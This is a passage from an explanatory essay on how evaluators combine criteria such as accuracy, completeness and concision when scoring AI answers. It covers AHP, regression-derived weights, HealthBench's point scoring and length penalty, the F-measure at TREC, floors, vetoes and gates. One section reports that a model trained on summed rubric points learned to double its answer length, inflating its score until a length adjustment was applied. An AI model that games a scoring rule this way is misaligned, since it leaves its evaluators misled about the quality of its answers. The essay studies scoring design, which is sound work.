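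If the expert had said four times instead of six, the weights would be about 0.62, 0.24 and 0.14, with a consistency ratio of about 0.02. If the expert had called accuracy and concision equally important, the consistency ratio would be about 0.3, and the expert would have to reconsider. A low consistency ratio only shows that the expert's judgments are consistent with each other. AHP also assumes that people can say how many times more important one criterion is than another. Unless the analyst mentions the ranges of the scores, it has the fault that swing weighting was meant to correct.

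#### Weights from a regression

Another approach is to have people rate both the separate aspects of an answer and the answer overall, then work out which weights connect the two. Kamoda, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment*, took 300 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each question had two answers by people and two by ChatGPT. Three crowdworkers rated each of the 1,200 answers from 0 to 3 on overall acceptability and on factuality. They also rated formality and the amount of information from −1 to 1, with 0 as the ideal. On the information scale, −1 means too little and 1 means too much, so it covers both completeness and concision.

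The researchers converted each rating into its distance from the ideal, so that a perfect rating counts as 0 and the worst possible rating as −1. A linear regression on 80% of the data then gave these weights:

- factuality: 2.048
- amount of information: 0.739
- formality: 0.335

On the remaining 20%, acceptability as predicted from the three ratings had a correlation of 0.853 with the acceptability that people had given.

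The researchers conclude that factuality matters most, with roughly three times the weight of the amount of information. That ratio compares the full ranges of the two scales. A single step down lowers the predicted acceptability by about the same amount on either scale. Dropping from 3 to 2 on factuality lowers it by 0.68, a third of the 2.048 weight, and going from the right amount of information to too much or too little lowers it by 0.74. In this formula, too much information is exactly as bad as too little.

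The result looks very different from the regression by Jahan and colleagues, in which factuality had a weight of only 0.05, but the raters and the measurements also differed. Kamoda and colleagues gave their raters ten web pages to help them check the facts, which probably made factuality count for more. The same people rated both factuality and acceptability, so their impression of one could affect their rating of the other and raise the correlation. Jahan and colleagues used an automatic checker, and their voters may not have checked anything.

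ChatGPT's answers averaged about 2.4 for acceptability, and the human answers averaged between 1.1 and 1.4. A formula can get a high correlation partly by separating these two groups, so its weights may not suit a comparison between two good systems.

Fitting weights this way assumes that the overall ratings are right and that the formula should reproduce them. If readers miss errors stated confidently, the weights will reflect that. One reason to use the formula anyway is that it can be applied to new answers with little effort. Kamoda and colleagues had a language model rate the three qualities separately and combined its ratings with the regression weights. The combined score matched people's acceptability ratings more closely than the other automatic measures tested.

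#### Weights from the scores themselves

Bang and colleagues try to set the weights without relying on anyone's opinion of which criteria are important. Their system, UniScore, starts from an outside signal, such as the number of people who voted a product review helpful. It takes the texts with the highest and lowest signals, for example the top and bottom 5%, and a small language model scores both groups from 1 to 5 on each criterion. Criteria that separate the two groups more get more weight.

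UniScore measures this separation with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 if the two groups have identical distributions of scores and 1 if they have no score in common. If half of the low group gets a 2 and half a 3, while half of the high group gets a 3 and half a 4, the distance is about 0.71. Software converts differences between these distances into the ratios that AHP needs. These ratios are consistent by design, so the consistency ratio no longer tests anyone's judgment. Bang and colleagues tested the method on Amazon reviews and on texts related to depression, and found that it predicted about as well as other methods.

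The distance depends on how much the scores of good and poor texts overlap, not on how far apart they are. It is 1 if every good text gets a 4 on a criterion and every poor one gets a 3, and it is still 1 if they get 5 and 1. Bang and colleagues see this as an advantage because language models tend to give scores near the middle of the scale, which can lead a regression to undervalue a useful criterion.

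But how well a criterion separates two groups doesn't show how much it matters. If all the texts are equally accurate, accuracy gets almost no weight, however much harm an error would do in the next text. The weights also depend on the outside signal, so if voters reward long reviews, a criterion that tracks length will get a large weight.

### How HealthBench adds up its points

HealthBench is probably the best-known example of weighted addition for AI answers. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese clinical cases, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 for each. A criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli and colleagues quote one worth +7, for saying that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and one worth −8, for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. A language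 model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is

score = points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points available

Each criterion has a label such as accuracy, completeness or communication quality, but nobody sets an overall weight for each quality. Its influence depends on how many criteria of that kind the physicians wrote for a conversation and how many points they gave them. Every conversation counts equally in the final average, so a 5-point criterion makes up half of a conversation's score if 10 positive points are available, but only a twentieth if 100 are.

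Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give worked examples from tests of their company's own medical assistant. In one, a clinician describes a patient with haemophilia who is still bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for specific doses of the clotting factor. It takes away 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. The assistant mentioned fluids but did not say to call for help or give a dose, so it earned −10 + 7, or −3, out of a possible 25, a score of −0.12. An early instruction to call for help would have raised that to 17/25, or 0.68. This one piece of advice changes the total by 20 points, although no criterion is worth more than 10.

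In another example, the patient has drug-resistant tuberculosis and falling oxygen levels, and the answer again left out the emergency referral. This rubric had only two criteria, worth 5 points each. The answer earned 5 points for being relevant, so it scored 0.5. The same omission lowered the score by 0.8 in one case and 0.5 in the other because the two rubrics were written differently. *ClinConsensus* calls HealthBench's scoring compensatory for this reason and uses thresholds in its own rule.

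Since a score can be negative, HealthBench also clips scores to between 0 and 1, and the result depends on whether clipping comes before or after averaging. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the official procedure, which averages the scores for all conversations and then clips the average. Ravichandran and colleagues clip each answer's score before averaging. If one answer scores −0.5 and another 0.5, the official result is 0 and theirs is 0.25, because clipping each score first makes a harmful answer count the same as a useless one.

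### Adding a penalty for length

The original formula has no term for concision. An extra sentence can earn points, and it loses them only if it meets a negative criterion, so long answers tend to score well. HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, corrects for this with

adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

The evaluator lowers the score of an answer longer than 2,000 characters and raises the score of a shorter one. It adjusts each answer's score before averaging and clips only the final mean, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), an index of medical benchmarks.

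In *KMed-31B Technical Report*, Heo, Han and colleagues (2026) applied the adjustment to their own medical model and three others. They used a c of 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional and 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of the original HealthBench. On the table's 100-point scale, every extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by 2.9 points on Professional and 7.8 on Hard.

| Model | Hard, unadjusted | Hard, adjusted | Professional, unadjusted | Professional, adjusted |
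|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.87 | 25.25 | 50.20 | 43.10 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 38.59 | 41.21 | 62.36 | 59.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.29 | 31.97 | 67.94 | 57.76 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 22.95 | 18.50 | 37.92 | 34.17 |

On Hard, KMed-31B falls from first place to third. Its answers there averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with about 1,700 for GPT-5.6-sol. On Professional, GPT-5.6-sol overtakes Claude Opus 5.

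In MCDA terms, the adjustment adds concision to the sum as a criterion with a linear value function and a weight of c. Someone chooses c in advance, whereas Arena estimates the effect of length from votes. Readers who prefer a different value can work out its effect. On Hard, for example, KMed-31B and Claude Opus 5 would tie if every 1,000 characters lowered the score by about 2.7 points. The single target of 2,000 characters is harder to defend because the right length depends on the question.

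Leaving out concision has larger effects when a developer trains a model on the score. Heo and colleagues compared two ways of rewarding a model. In one, a judge checked each rubric criterion separately and a formula added up the points. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score. After 200 steps, the model trained on added points met 89.6% of the positive criteria, compared with 72.9% for the other. It also scored higher on Hard before adjustment, 56.19 against 50.50. But its answers had grown to about twice the length of the other model's, and after adjustment it scored only 3.82, against 31.94.

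The researchers suggest that a judge giving one score stops raising it once further details no longer change its overall assessment of the answer, whereas the sum keeps rising with each detail. They chose the single score for their final model. This is a good argument for training on an overall judgment, but a weaker one against addition in general, because the sum they tested had no penalty for length. A length penalty might have removed much of the problem. They also trained most versions only once, although a gap of 28 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

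### Checking whether the weights are right

One advantage of written weights is that other people can test them. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) call a rubric's weights "a testable claim about relative importance". They took 60 rubrics written by human experts for two benchmarks of practical work, GDPval and Terminal-Bench. For each task, GPT-5.5 invented five relevant experts, and a model playing these experts voted on whether each criterion was essential. The researchers then checked whether criteria with more votes had larger weights.

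Twelve rubrics could not be tested because all their criteria got the same number of votes. Among the other 48, the rank correlation between weights and votes averaged only +0.195, and it was negative in 10, where the more essential criteria tended to have smaller weights.

The negative correlations don't establish that these experts got their weights backwards. The panel was a language model, so a negative correlation shows only that the model and the human author disagree, and the author may be right. Rank correlations over a short list of criteria are also noisy, and some of the 10 could be negative by chance. In addition, the panel was asked about importance without being given the range over which answers vary. An author might reasonably give few points to an essential step that nearly every answer includes, and more to one that separates good answers from mediocre ones.

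Aich and colleagues also calculated what share of its score an answer can keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. They counted a criterion as essential if most of the panel voted for it, and assumed the answer failed the one with the smallest weight, which is the most lenient case. The average was 95.0%, even though the experts had given essential criteria 83.5% of the total weight. When the researchers moved weight from essential to inessential criteria, the share an answer could keep rose to as much as 99.6%.

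The figure of 95% partly reflects the length of the lists. An answer that fails one of 20 equally weighted criteria still scores 95%, which may be fair if the criteria are similarly important but is much too generous if the missing item is an instruction to call an ambulance. Giving that item five times the weight of each of the others lowers the score only to 79%. The score would fall below half only if the item outweighed the other 19 combined.

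## The case for limiting how far one criterion can make up for another

Some evaluators would stop adding scores together rather than give an essential item a huge weight. They argue that no amount of brevity can make up for a false answer, so the rule for combining scores should either penalise uneven scores or allow no trade-off between accuracy and the other criteria.

The earlier example of the two medicines supports limiting how far one criterion can make up for another, but it doesn't show how strict the limit should be. The options range from averages that slightly favour balanced systems to vetoes that a single bad score can trigger.

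### Averages that penalise imbalance

The geometric mean is the mildest option. For three criteria, the evaluator multiplies the scores and takes the cube root. Terse's scores multiply to 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.324, which has a cube root of 0.687. The table compares this with two stricter options, the harmonic mean and the minimum. The harmonic mean is 3 divided by the sum of 1/score over the three criteria, and the minimum is the lowest of the three scores.

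| System | Plain average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 0.733 | 0.687 | 0.635 | 0.40 |
| Thorough | 0.717 | 0.684 | 0.651 | 0.45 |
| Balanced | 0.700 | 0.697 | 0.693 | 0.65 |

Balanced ranks last on the plain average and first on every other measure. Terse and Thorough swap places between the geometric and harmonic means, although only 0.003 separates them on the geometric mean.

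A geometric mean rewards proportional gains equally. Raising Terse's completeness by 10%, from 0.40 to 0.44, increases its overall score as much as raising its accuracy by 10%, from 0.90 to 0.99. In a plain average, the accuracy gain would add more than twice as much as the completeness gain.

Ranking systems by geometric mean gives the same order as adding up the logarithms of their scores, which in MCDA terms is an additive model whose value functions rise steeply at low scores and then flatten. The harmonic mean also has an additive form, with steeper curves. Under both means, strength on one criterion can therefore still make up for weakness on another, but the lower the weak score, the larger the gain needed elsewhere to offset a further drop. The minimum doesn't allow this, because improving any criterion except the weakest has no effect on it.

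A rule that works with proportions needs a meaningful zero. If the raters had scored from 1 to 5 and nobody had converted their ratings to the 0-to-1 scale, the geometric means would be 3.80 for Terse, 3.79 for Balanced and 3.77 for Thorough, and Terse would win. If each criterion were instead rescaled so that the worst of the three answers got 0 and the best got 1, Terse and Thorough would both get a geometric mean of zero, because Terse is the worst on completeness and Thorough is the worst on accuracy and concision.

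None of these averages protects accuracy in particular. Thorough's lowest score is for concision, so under the minimum rule it loses for being wordy, regardless of its accuracy. The geometric mean doesn't fully solve the problem of the two medicines either, because the rate at which it trades completeness for concision doesn't depend on accuracy. An evaluator who is mainly worried about false answers needs a rule that treats accuracy differently from the other criteria.

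### How the F-measure sets an exchange rate

The best-known average of this kind is the F-measure. The F1 score that Jafari and colleagues used is its simplest version, and the general formula is

F = (β² + 1) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

where P is precision, R is recall and β sets how much recall matters. When β is 1, F is the ordinary harmonic mean.

The formula goes back to *Evaluation*, a chapter of a textbook on information retrieval (van Rijsbergen, 1979). Van Rijsbergen worked with E, which is 1 − F, and began with conditions on how a person orders pairs of precision and recall values. The person must be able to compare any two pairs, and the preferences must not be circular. If higher precision is better at one level of recall, it must be better at every level. Given these and a few more technical conditions, a theorem from measurement theory guarantees that precision and recall can each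 be rescaled so that the sum of the rescaled values reproduces the person's order.

The theorem doesn't fix the scales. Van Rijsbergen chose ones based on 1/P and 1/R, which fit a further assumption, that each extra point of recall is worth less than the one before. F then equals

1 / (α/P + (1 − α)/R), with α = 1/(β² + 1)

The exchange rate follows from a little calculus. A small increase in recall raises F in proportion to (1 − α)/R², and the same increase in precision raises it in proportion to α/P². Dividing the first by the second gives

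worth of one point of recall, in points of precision = β² × (P/R)²

A point of recall and a point of precision add equally to the combined score when recall is β times precision. (The chapter prints this ratio upside down, as P/R = β, which doesn't follow from its own formula.) With a β of 5, a point of recall adds 25 times as much as a point of precision when the two scores are equal, although people often describe this setting as making recall five times as important. The rate drops as recall pulls ahead, and reaches one to one when recall is five times precision.

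Van Rijsbergen acknowledged the weak point of this foundation. A physicist can compare two masses on a scale, but nobody has an independent way to show that one pair of precision and recall values is better than another. He therefore assumed an order for these pairs and argued that its properties were reasonable.

The derivation also justifies only the order in which the measure ranks results. Van Rijsbergen noted that any transformation of the measure that preserves this order would work equally well, and warned that averaging over many queries may not be legitimate. Averaging F scores therefore has the same weakness as averaging ordinal ratings. Changing the gaps between scores can change which system has the highest average, even when the order of the scores stays the same.

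In *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021) made this objection to most of the standard retrieval measures, arguing that they are not interval scales and so averages and many significance tests have no proper basis. Moffat (2022) replied in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* that the numbers are legitimate if there is an outside reason for each value, such as how useful the result is to a person. Moffat's test seems fair, but it is demanding because somebody using the F-measure, for example, has to explain why β should be 5 and not 3.

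### Definition questions at TREC

In 2003, the organisers of TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had to choose a β to evaluate systems that answered questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" with fragments of news articles. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes the pilot, in which two assessors judged eight runs, labelled A to H, on 25 questions. A run is one system's full set of answers.

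Each assessor first scored whole answers from 0 to 10 for content and for organisation, and content counted for much more in the final score. In both sets of scores, F ranked first, A ranked second, and C and H took the last two places.

The assessors then listed "nuggets" for each question, which are facts that an assessor can mark as present or absent. A vital nugget is one that any good answer must contain. *Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2005) reproduces a later list for "What is the Cassini space probe?" Half of its 16 nuggets are vital, including the probe's seven-year journey. The protests over the risk from its plutonium are only "okay".

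Recall is the share of vital nuggets that the answer contains. An answer gets no recall for okay nuggets, so it can't make up for a missing vital nugget with any number of them. Precision was harder, because it required a count of every fact in the answer, and assessors found this unworkable. Voorhees asks how many there are in the fragment "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". The organisers used length instead. An answer has an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each nugget it contains, whether vital or okay. If it is within its allowance, its precision is 1. Otherwise

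precision = allowance ÷ length

This "precision" measures concision, so the TREC score combined completeness with concision and left out accuracy. A false statement lowered a system's score only by making the answer longer.

One answer to "Who is Christopher Reeve?" contained two of the three vital nuggets and one okay nugget, so its recall was 2/3 and its allowance was 300 characters. It was about 170 characters long, so its precision was perfect, although two of its five fragments matched nothing on the list. With a β of 5, its F is 0.675. A padded answer of 3,000 characters that also included the third vital nugget would have a precision of 0.13 but a higher F, 0.80. With a β of 3, the padded answer would score lower than the original, 0.61 against 0.69.

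The pilot used a β of 5 for its main results. Voorhees called the value arbitrary, though it reflected the assessors' emphasis on content and the fact that length is a crude measure of precision.

| Run | Average length (characters) | F with β = 5, judged by the question's author | F with β = 5, judged by the other assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 936 | 0.688 | 0.757 |
| A | 1,121 | 0.606 | 0.687 |
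| D | 282 | 0.568 | 0.669 |
| G | 165 | 0.562 | 0.671 |
| E | 534 | 0.555 | 0.657 |
| B | 1,237 | 0.467 | 0.522 |
| C | 85 | 0.349 | 0.384 |
| H | 34 | 0.330 | 0.365 |

The two assessors produced the same order except that D and G changed places. Changing β affected the order far more. Voorhees recalculated the scores with two lower values of β, using the same answers and the same judgments from the question authors, and G came first both times. F, whose answers were nearly six times as long as G's, fell to second and then to third. B, the wordiest run, fell from sixth to last.

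Voorhees considered this useful because different values of β can represent users with different preferences. But an official ranking needs one value, and the first full evaluation, TREC 2003, also used 5. *TREC2003 QA at BBN*, by Xu, Licuanan and Weischedel, reports how well a simple program scored under that rule. Their company, BBN Technologies, had entered three runs built with elaborate language-processing software. Shortly afterwards, they submitted a baseline that copied out sentences mentioning the subject, skipping very repetitive ones, until the answer passed 4,000 characters. NIST scored it at 0.49, higher than every official run except BBN's three, the best of which got 0.555.

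Xu and colleagues offered two explanations. The systems of the time may have been immature, or the measure may have given recall too much weight, so that long answers scored higher than they deserved. Their figures fit the second explanation. Perfect precision on every question would have raised their best run's score only to 0.614, while perfect recall would have raised it to 0.797.

The organisers cut β from 5 to 3 for 2004 because, according to Lin and Demner-Fushman, 5 had favoured recall too heavily. When precision and recall are equal, this lowers the value of a point of recall from 25 points of precision to 9. Part of the 2003 ranking was also noise. Voorhees reports in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* that two runs' scores on the 50 questions had to differ by about 0.1 for 95% confidence that one run was really better, and relatively few pairs differed by that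 much. BBN's best run was only 0.065 ahead of the baseline that copied out sentences.

Researchers have since revived the method with language models. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) describes AutoNuggetizer, software that has a model write the nuggets, label them vital or okay, and look for them in each answer. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) applies it to systems that write answers from retrieved documents. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) explains that the software can also mark a nugget as partially supported, and that its developers report several recall scores that weight vital and okay nuggets differently. Users still have to decide whether okay nuggets should count.

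### Floors, strict priority and vetoes

A floor is a minimum score that a system must reach on a criterion, regardless of its scores on the others. With a floor of 0.5 on every criterion, Terse fails on completeness and Thorough fails on concision, so only Balanced passes. A floor of 0.7 would rule out all three systems. A floor of 0.42 would rule out only Terse, and the evaluator would need another rule to choose between Thorough and Balanced.

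Floors can differ between criteria. An evaluator who cares most about false statements could set a floor of 0.78 for accuracy and none for the other criteria. Thorough would fail, and the evaluator could then compare Terse and Balanced by weighted sum.

The evaluator should apply the accuracy floor to each answer before averaging the results, because the argument that brevity can't redeem a false answer is about individual answers. A floor on the average wouldn't distinguish a system that makes a few small mistakes in every answer from one that gives four perfect answers for each entirely false one. Both could have an average accuracy of 0.80 and pass a floor of 0.78.

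Under strict priority, the most important criterion alone decides the ranking, and the next one only breaks ties. If accuracy comes first, Terse wins with 0.90. This is the most literal way to put truth above everything else, but average scores almost never tie exactly, so completeness and concision would hardly ever matter. A system with an accuracy of 0.901 would beat Terse even if it left out nearly everything the asker needed. A system that gave only blank answers would beat both if an evaluator gave those answers full marks for accuracy.

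One possible repair is to treat small differences as ties, but this can produce a cycle. Suppose a gap in accuracy of 0.12 or less counts as a tie, and completeness breaks ties. Terse and Balanced then tie on accuracy, and Balanced wins on completeness. Balanced and Thorough also tie on accuracy, and Thorough wins on completeness. But Terse beats Thorough on accuracy, because they differ by 0.15. The psychologist Amos Tversky described this pattern in people's choices in 1969. Sorting the systems into fixed accuracy bands prevents the cycle, but each boundary is then a threshold much like a floor.

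Bernard Roy, a French operations researcher, took a different approach in the 1960s with a family of methods named ELECTRE, which compare options two at a time. One option outranks another if it is at least as good on criteria that carry enough of the total weight, and if it isn't so far behind on any single criterion that it triggers a veto.

Suppose each criterion carries a third of the weight, a system needs two-thirds of the weight in its favor to outrank another, and trailing by more than 0.5 on any criterion is a veto that prevents it from doing so. Terse leads Thorough on accuracy and concision, which gives it the two-thirds, but it trails by 0.55 on completeness, so it can't outrank Thorough. Thorough leads on only one criterion, so it can't outrank Terse either. Terse outranks Balanced, which it trails by only 0.25 on completeness, and Balanced outranks Thorough, which it trails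 by 0.30.

In this basic version, the size of a lead doesn't matter, so Terse's lead of 0.45 over Thorough on concision counts no more than a lead of 0.01 would. The method therefore depends less on the steps between ratings being equal, although the veto still depends on the size of a difference. The results may not form a ranking. Here Terse outranks Balanced and Balanced outranks Thorough, but Terse doesn't outrank Thorough. With a stricter veto, applied at a deficit of 0.2, no system would outrank any other.

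### Gates in current use

Recent work on AI often uses a gate, which is a floor that sets an answer's whole score to zero if the answer fails it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use one to train a model that answers questions about images. Each question has its own rubric, whose criteria are either essential or additional. The model writes eight answers, a grader scores them on each criterion, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The reward for an answer is

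reward = content mask × format mask × weighted sum of the criterion scores

The criterion scores run from 0 to 1. The content mask is 0 in two cases and 1 otherwise:

- the answer scores below 0.5 on at least one essential criterion
- the answer scores at least 0.5 but less than 1 on two or more essential criteria

The format mask is 0 if the answer gets stuck in a repetitive loop or mixes languages. An answer that exceeds the length limit also scores 0, which sets a crude minimum standard for concision.

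Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria with weights of 0.4 and two additional ones with weights of 0.1, and an answer fully meets both additional criteria. If it scores 1 and 0.5 on the essential criteria, its reward is 0.80. If the 0.5 drops to 0.49, the weighted sum is still almost 0.80, but the reward is 0. If it scores 0.5 on both essential criteria, the sum is 0.60 and the reward is also 0.

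The gate's standard isn't fixed either, because Yu and colleagues first rescale each criterion's scores within the group of eight answers. Suppose the threshold for rescaled scores is 0.5, and an answer scores 0.65 on an essential criterion before rescaling. If the worst and best answers in the group score 0 and 1, its score stays 0.65 and it passes. If the worst answer scores 0.4 instead, the 0.65 becomes 0.42 and the answer fails, so an answer can fail because another answer got better. This may be sensible in training, where the aim is to tell the eight answers apart, but it would be an odd way to certify a product.

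The base model averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks. Training it with rewards for verifiably correct final answers raised the average to between 76.4 and 77.4, depending on which of three datasets the researchers used. The rubric method raised it to between 77.7 and 78.2, which is 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than the simpler method on the same data. The two methods differ in several ways, so these figures don't show how much the gate contributed. The researchers also reported the saved version of each model that had the best average on those same benchmarks, which inflates the scores for both methods.

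Gates are also common in tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out work on a computer. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains well over a thousand professional tasks, and its most common scoring pattern is "gate-and-score". In a machining task, for example, the agent's program scores 0 if it makes the cutting tool collide with anything, regardless of other progress. This is hard to argue with, since nobody would run that program on a real machine. If there is no collision, software measures how closely the finished surface matches the design.

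Sun and colleagues report both the mean score and the full-pass rate, which is the share of tasks with full credit. On the easiest of three tiers, with 67 tasks, the two measures disagree about two agents that both use GPT-5.5:

| Agent | Full-pass rate, easiest tier | Mean score, easiest tier | Full-pass rate, hardest tier | Mean score, hardest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 38.1% | 64.7 | 0.0% | 11.2 |
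| ALE-Claw | 32.8% | 67.4 | 2.6% | 12.8 |

Codex fully completes more of the easier tasks, but ALE-Claw, the researchers' own simple agent, makes more progress on average. Someone who will hand over the work unchecked should prefer Codex, while someone who will finish the job by hand may prefer ALE-Claw. Neither lead is secure, because Codex is ahead by three or four tasks in full passes, and its mean score had a standard deviation of about 2 points across repeated runs.

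On the hardest tier, most of the agents fully passed none of the 38 tasks, so the full-pass rate can't distinguish between them, even though their mean scores range from 0 to more than 11. A strict rule like this can be right for deciding whether to rely on an agent but nearly useless for measuring its progress.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, tested answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated about 3,000 answers on criteria that included accuracy, sourcing and context. The main finding was that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. An answer counted toward that figure if it had a significant issue on any criterion, however well it did on the others.

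That figure covers more than false answers. Significant problems affected accuracy in 20% of answers and sourcing in 31%. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing. Sourcing deserves that much influence on the verdict for a broadcaster, because an assistant can damage the broadcaster's reputation by wrongly attributing a claim to it. A reader who only wants to know what happened might care less about sourcing.

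This kind of count also depends on the number of criteria. If 10% of answers have a significant fault on any one criterion and the faults are independent, 27% have at least one fault across three criteria and 41% across five. Two studies that apply the same rule to different numbers of criteria will therefore get different totals for the same answers.

### Where to put the floor

Critics object that floors are arbitrary and that they magnify small errors in the ratings. Nothing in the ratings shows that 0.70 is an acceptable accuracy and 0.69 isn't. Suppose the floor is 0.70 and Thorough's true accuracy is 0.75. If the accuracy of its answers has a standard deviation of 0.25, the average over 20 questions has a standard error of about 0.056, and Thorough will fall below the floor by chance about 19% of the time. In an equal-weight sum, an error of 0.056 in accuracy would change the total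 by less than 0.02.

Results from TREC 2004 give an idea of how often human judgments vary in this way. Voorhees reports that 13 pairs of runs had identical answers to the questions that assessors scored with nuggets, but in one pair the assessors gave different scores on 12 of 64 questions. The average F scores of the two runs in a pair never differed by more than 0.012, because small errors tend to cancel in an average. If there is a floor on the final score, however, the same small error can make the difference between a pass and a fail.

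When the gate is applied to each answer, one mistaken zero among many answers does little harm. But the mistakes don't cancel entirely. If an answer must meet 20 essential criteria and the grader wrongly marks 2% of met criteria as failed, a perfect answer has a 33% chance of getting zero. Such mistakes lower the best systems' scores the most, so a long list of essential criteria makes those systems look closer to the rest than they are.

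Defenders reply that weights are arbitrary too. The TREC organisers had no better reason for a β of 5 than a hospital has for a floor of 0.70, and the effect of β is much harder to see. A doctor who has never heard of the F-measure can say whether one false statement in 20 is tolerable, but would struggle to say how many points of precision a point of recall is worth. Some decisions also have a threshold built in, because the hospital either buys the system or doesn't.

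A stronger objection is that a floor magnifies error, though evaluators can reduce the harm. They can collect more ratings for systems close to the floor, or fail a system only when its score is clearly below it. They can also make the cutoff gradual, so that credit shrinks steadily between, say, 0.75 and 0.65. Later versions of ELECTRE use graded thresholds for much the same reason. A gradual cutoff allows some compensation, but only within a range that the evaluator has chosen and can defend.

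It also helps to report how far the floor can move before the verdict changes. In the invented example, any common floor above 0.45 and up to 0.65 leaves only Balanced, so a hospital deciding between 0.5 and 0.6 would get the same verdict with either. If the verdict held only for floors between 0.64 and 0.65, the hospital should distrust it.

The reply works best for faults that graders can identify reliably and that make the rest of the answer worthless, such as a collision in a machining program or a wrong "yes" about two medicines. It works much less well for concision, because few people could say at what length an answer becomes worthless. Even if two raters agree that an answer is too long, one may still score it above the floor and the other below.

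## The case against any single ranking

Overall judgments, weighted sums and floors are all ways to reach a single verdict. Some critics argue that the ratings may not support one, and they make three separate claims that are easy to confuse.

The mildest objection to a single ranking is that the criteria share no unit. No fixed number of omissions equals one false statement, so somebody has to choose how much weight each criterion gets. This alone doesn't rule out a ranking, because a system that is more accurate, more concise and more complete than another is better even without a common unit.

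A stronger claim is that some pairs of systems cannot be compared overall, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The last claim, a mathematical one, is that no acceptable rule can combine separate rankings on several criteria into one overall ranking. Philosophers use "incommensurable" to mean either that things lack a common scale or that they cannot be compared. Here it means only that they lack a common scale.

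### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument that some pairs are not comparable comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and Ruth Chang developed it further. Suppose a doctor has studied the answers of Terse and Thorough. Terse is more accurate and much more concise, Thorough is much more complete, and the doctor doesn't think either is better overall.

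Neither Terse nor Thorough is better, but they aren't equally good either. Suppose a new version of Terse had an accuracy of 0.91 instead of 0.90 and was otherwise the same. It would be better than Terse, so if Terse and Thorough were equally good, it would also be better than Thorough. But the doctor doesn't think it is, because an extra 0.01 of accuracy hardly settles a choice between a system that leaves out most of what people need and one that makes more mistakes.

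A weighted sum can't represent this result. It gives each system a total, so either one total is higher or the two are equal, and even the smallest improvement breaks a tie.

One objection is that the doctor may just not know which system is better. Someone who can't tell which of two jars holds more coins still won't be able to tell after a coin is added to the left jar, even though one jar does hold more. Defenders of the argument answer that counting the coins would settle that question, whereas the doctor could know everything relevant about both systems and still be undecided. That answer works better for an invented table than for a real evaluation, where a difference of 0.01 is usually well within the error of the ratings.

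Philosophers who accept the argument disagree about what it shows. Raz concluded that such options are incomparable, meaning that there is no fact about which is better, and so it is rational to choose either.

Chang proposes a fourth relation, parity, alongside better, worse and equal. Her argument starts with a version of Terse so inaccurate that Thorough is clearly better, which makes the two systems comparable. It then raises Terse's accuracy in steps of 0.01 until it reaches 0.90. One tiny step on one criterion seems unlikely to make the systems incomparable, so they should still be comparable at the end. Since neither is better at that point and they are not equal, they must be on a par. Critics point out that the same reasoning would prove that adding grains of sand one at a time never turns a few grains into a heap.

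John Broome argued in "Is Incommensurability Vagueness?" (1997) that the trouble arises because "better overall" is vague, as "bald" is. To illustrate his view with weights, suppose accuracy should count twice as much as concision, but nothing settles whether completeness should have a weight of 0.25, 0.40 or something in between. Terse has a higher total than Thorough if that weight is below about 0.313, and a lower one if it is above. Raising Terse's accuracy to 0.91 moves the boundary only to about 0.318, which is still inside the disputed range, so it remains indeterminate whether Terse is better.

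Broome also thought that vagueness and incomparability could not coexist. If a zone of incomparable systems had vague edges, it would be false that Thorough is better than some system at the edge, but not quite false that this system is better than Thorough. Broome held that this asymmetry makes the system at the edge simply better, so the edge is not vague after all. Some philosophers deny that the asymmetry makes it better.

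How an evaluator should regard a formula depends on which of these readings is right. If Broome is right, giving completeness a weight of 0.30 is like setting the age of adulthood at 18. It draws a sharp line where none existed, which can be sensible if everybody knows the line was chosen. If Raz or Chang is right, the formula's scores imply a difference in overall quality that doesn't exist. Chang's parity at least allows an evaluator to say that Terse and Thorough are of a similar standard and that some third system is not. On any of these readings, Terse's lead of 0.733 to 0.717 with equal weights isn't enough to call it the better system.

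### Arrow's theorem, with criteria in place of voters

The claim about rules comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 proof that no method of combining voters' rankings of candidates can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha, 2011) applied this result to how scientists choose between theories.

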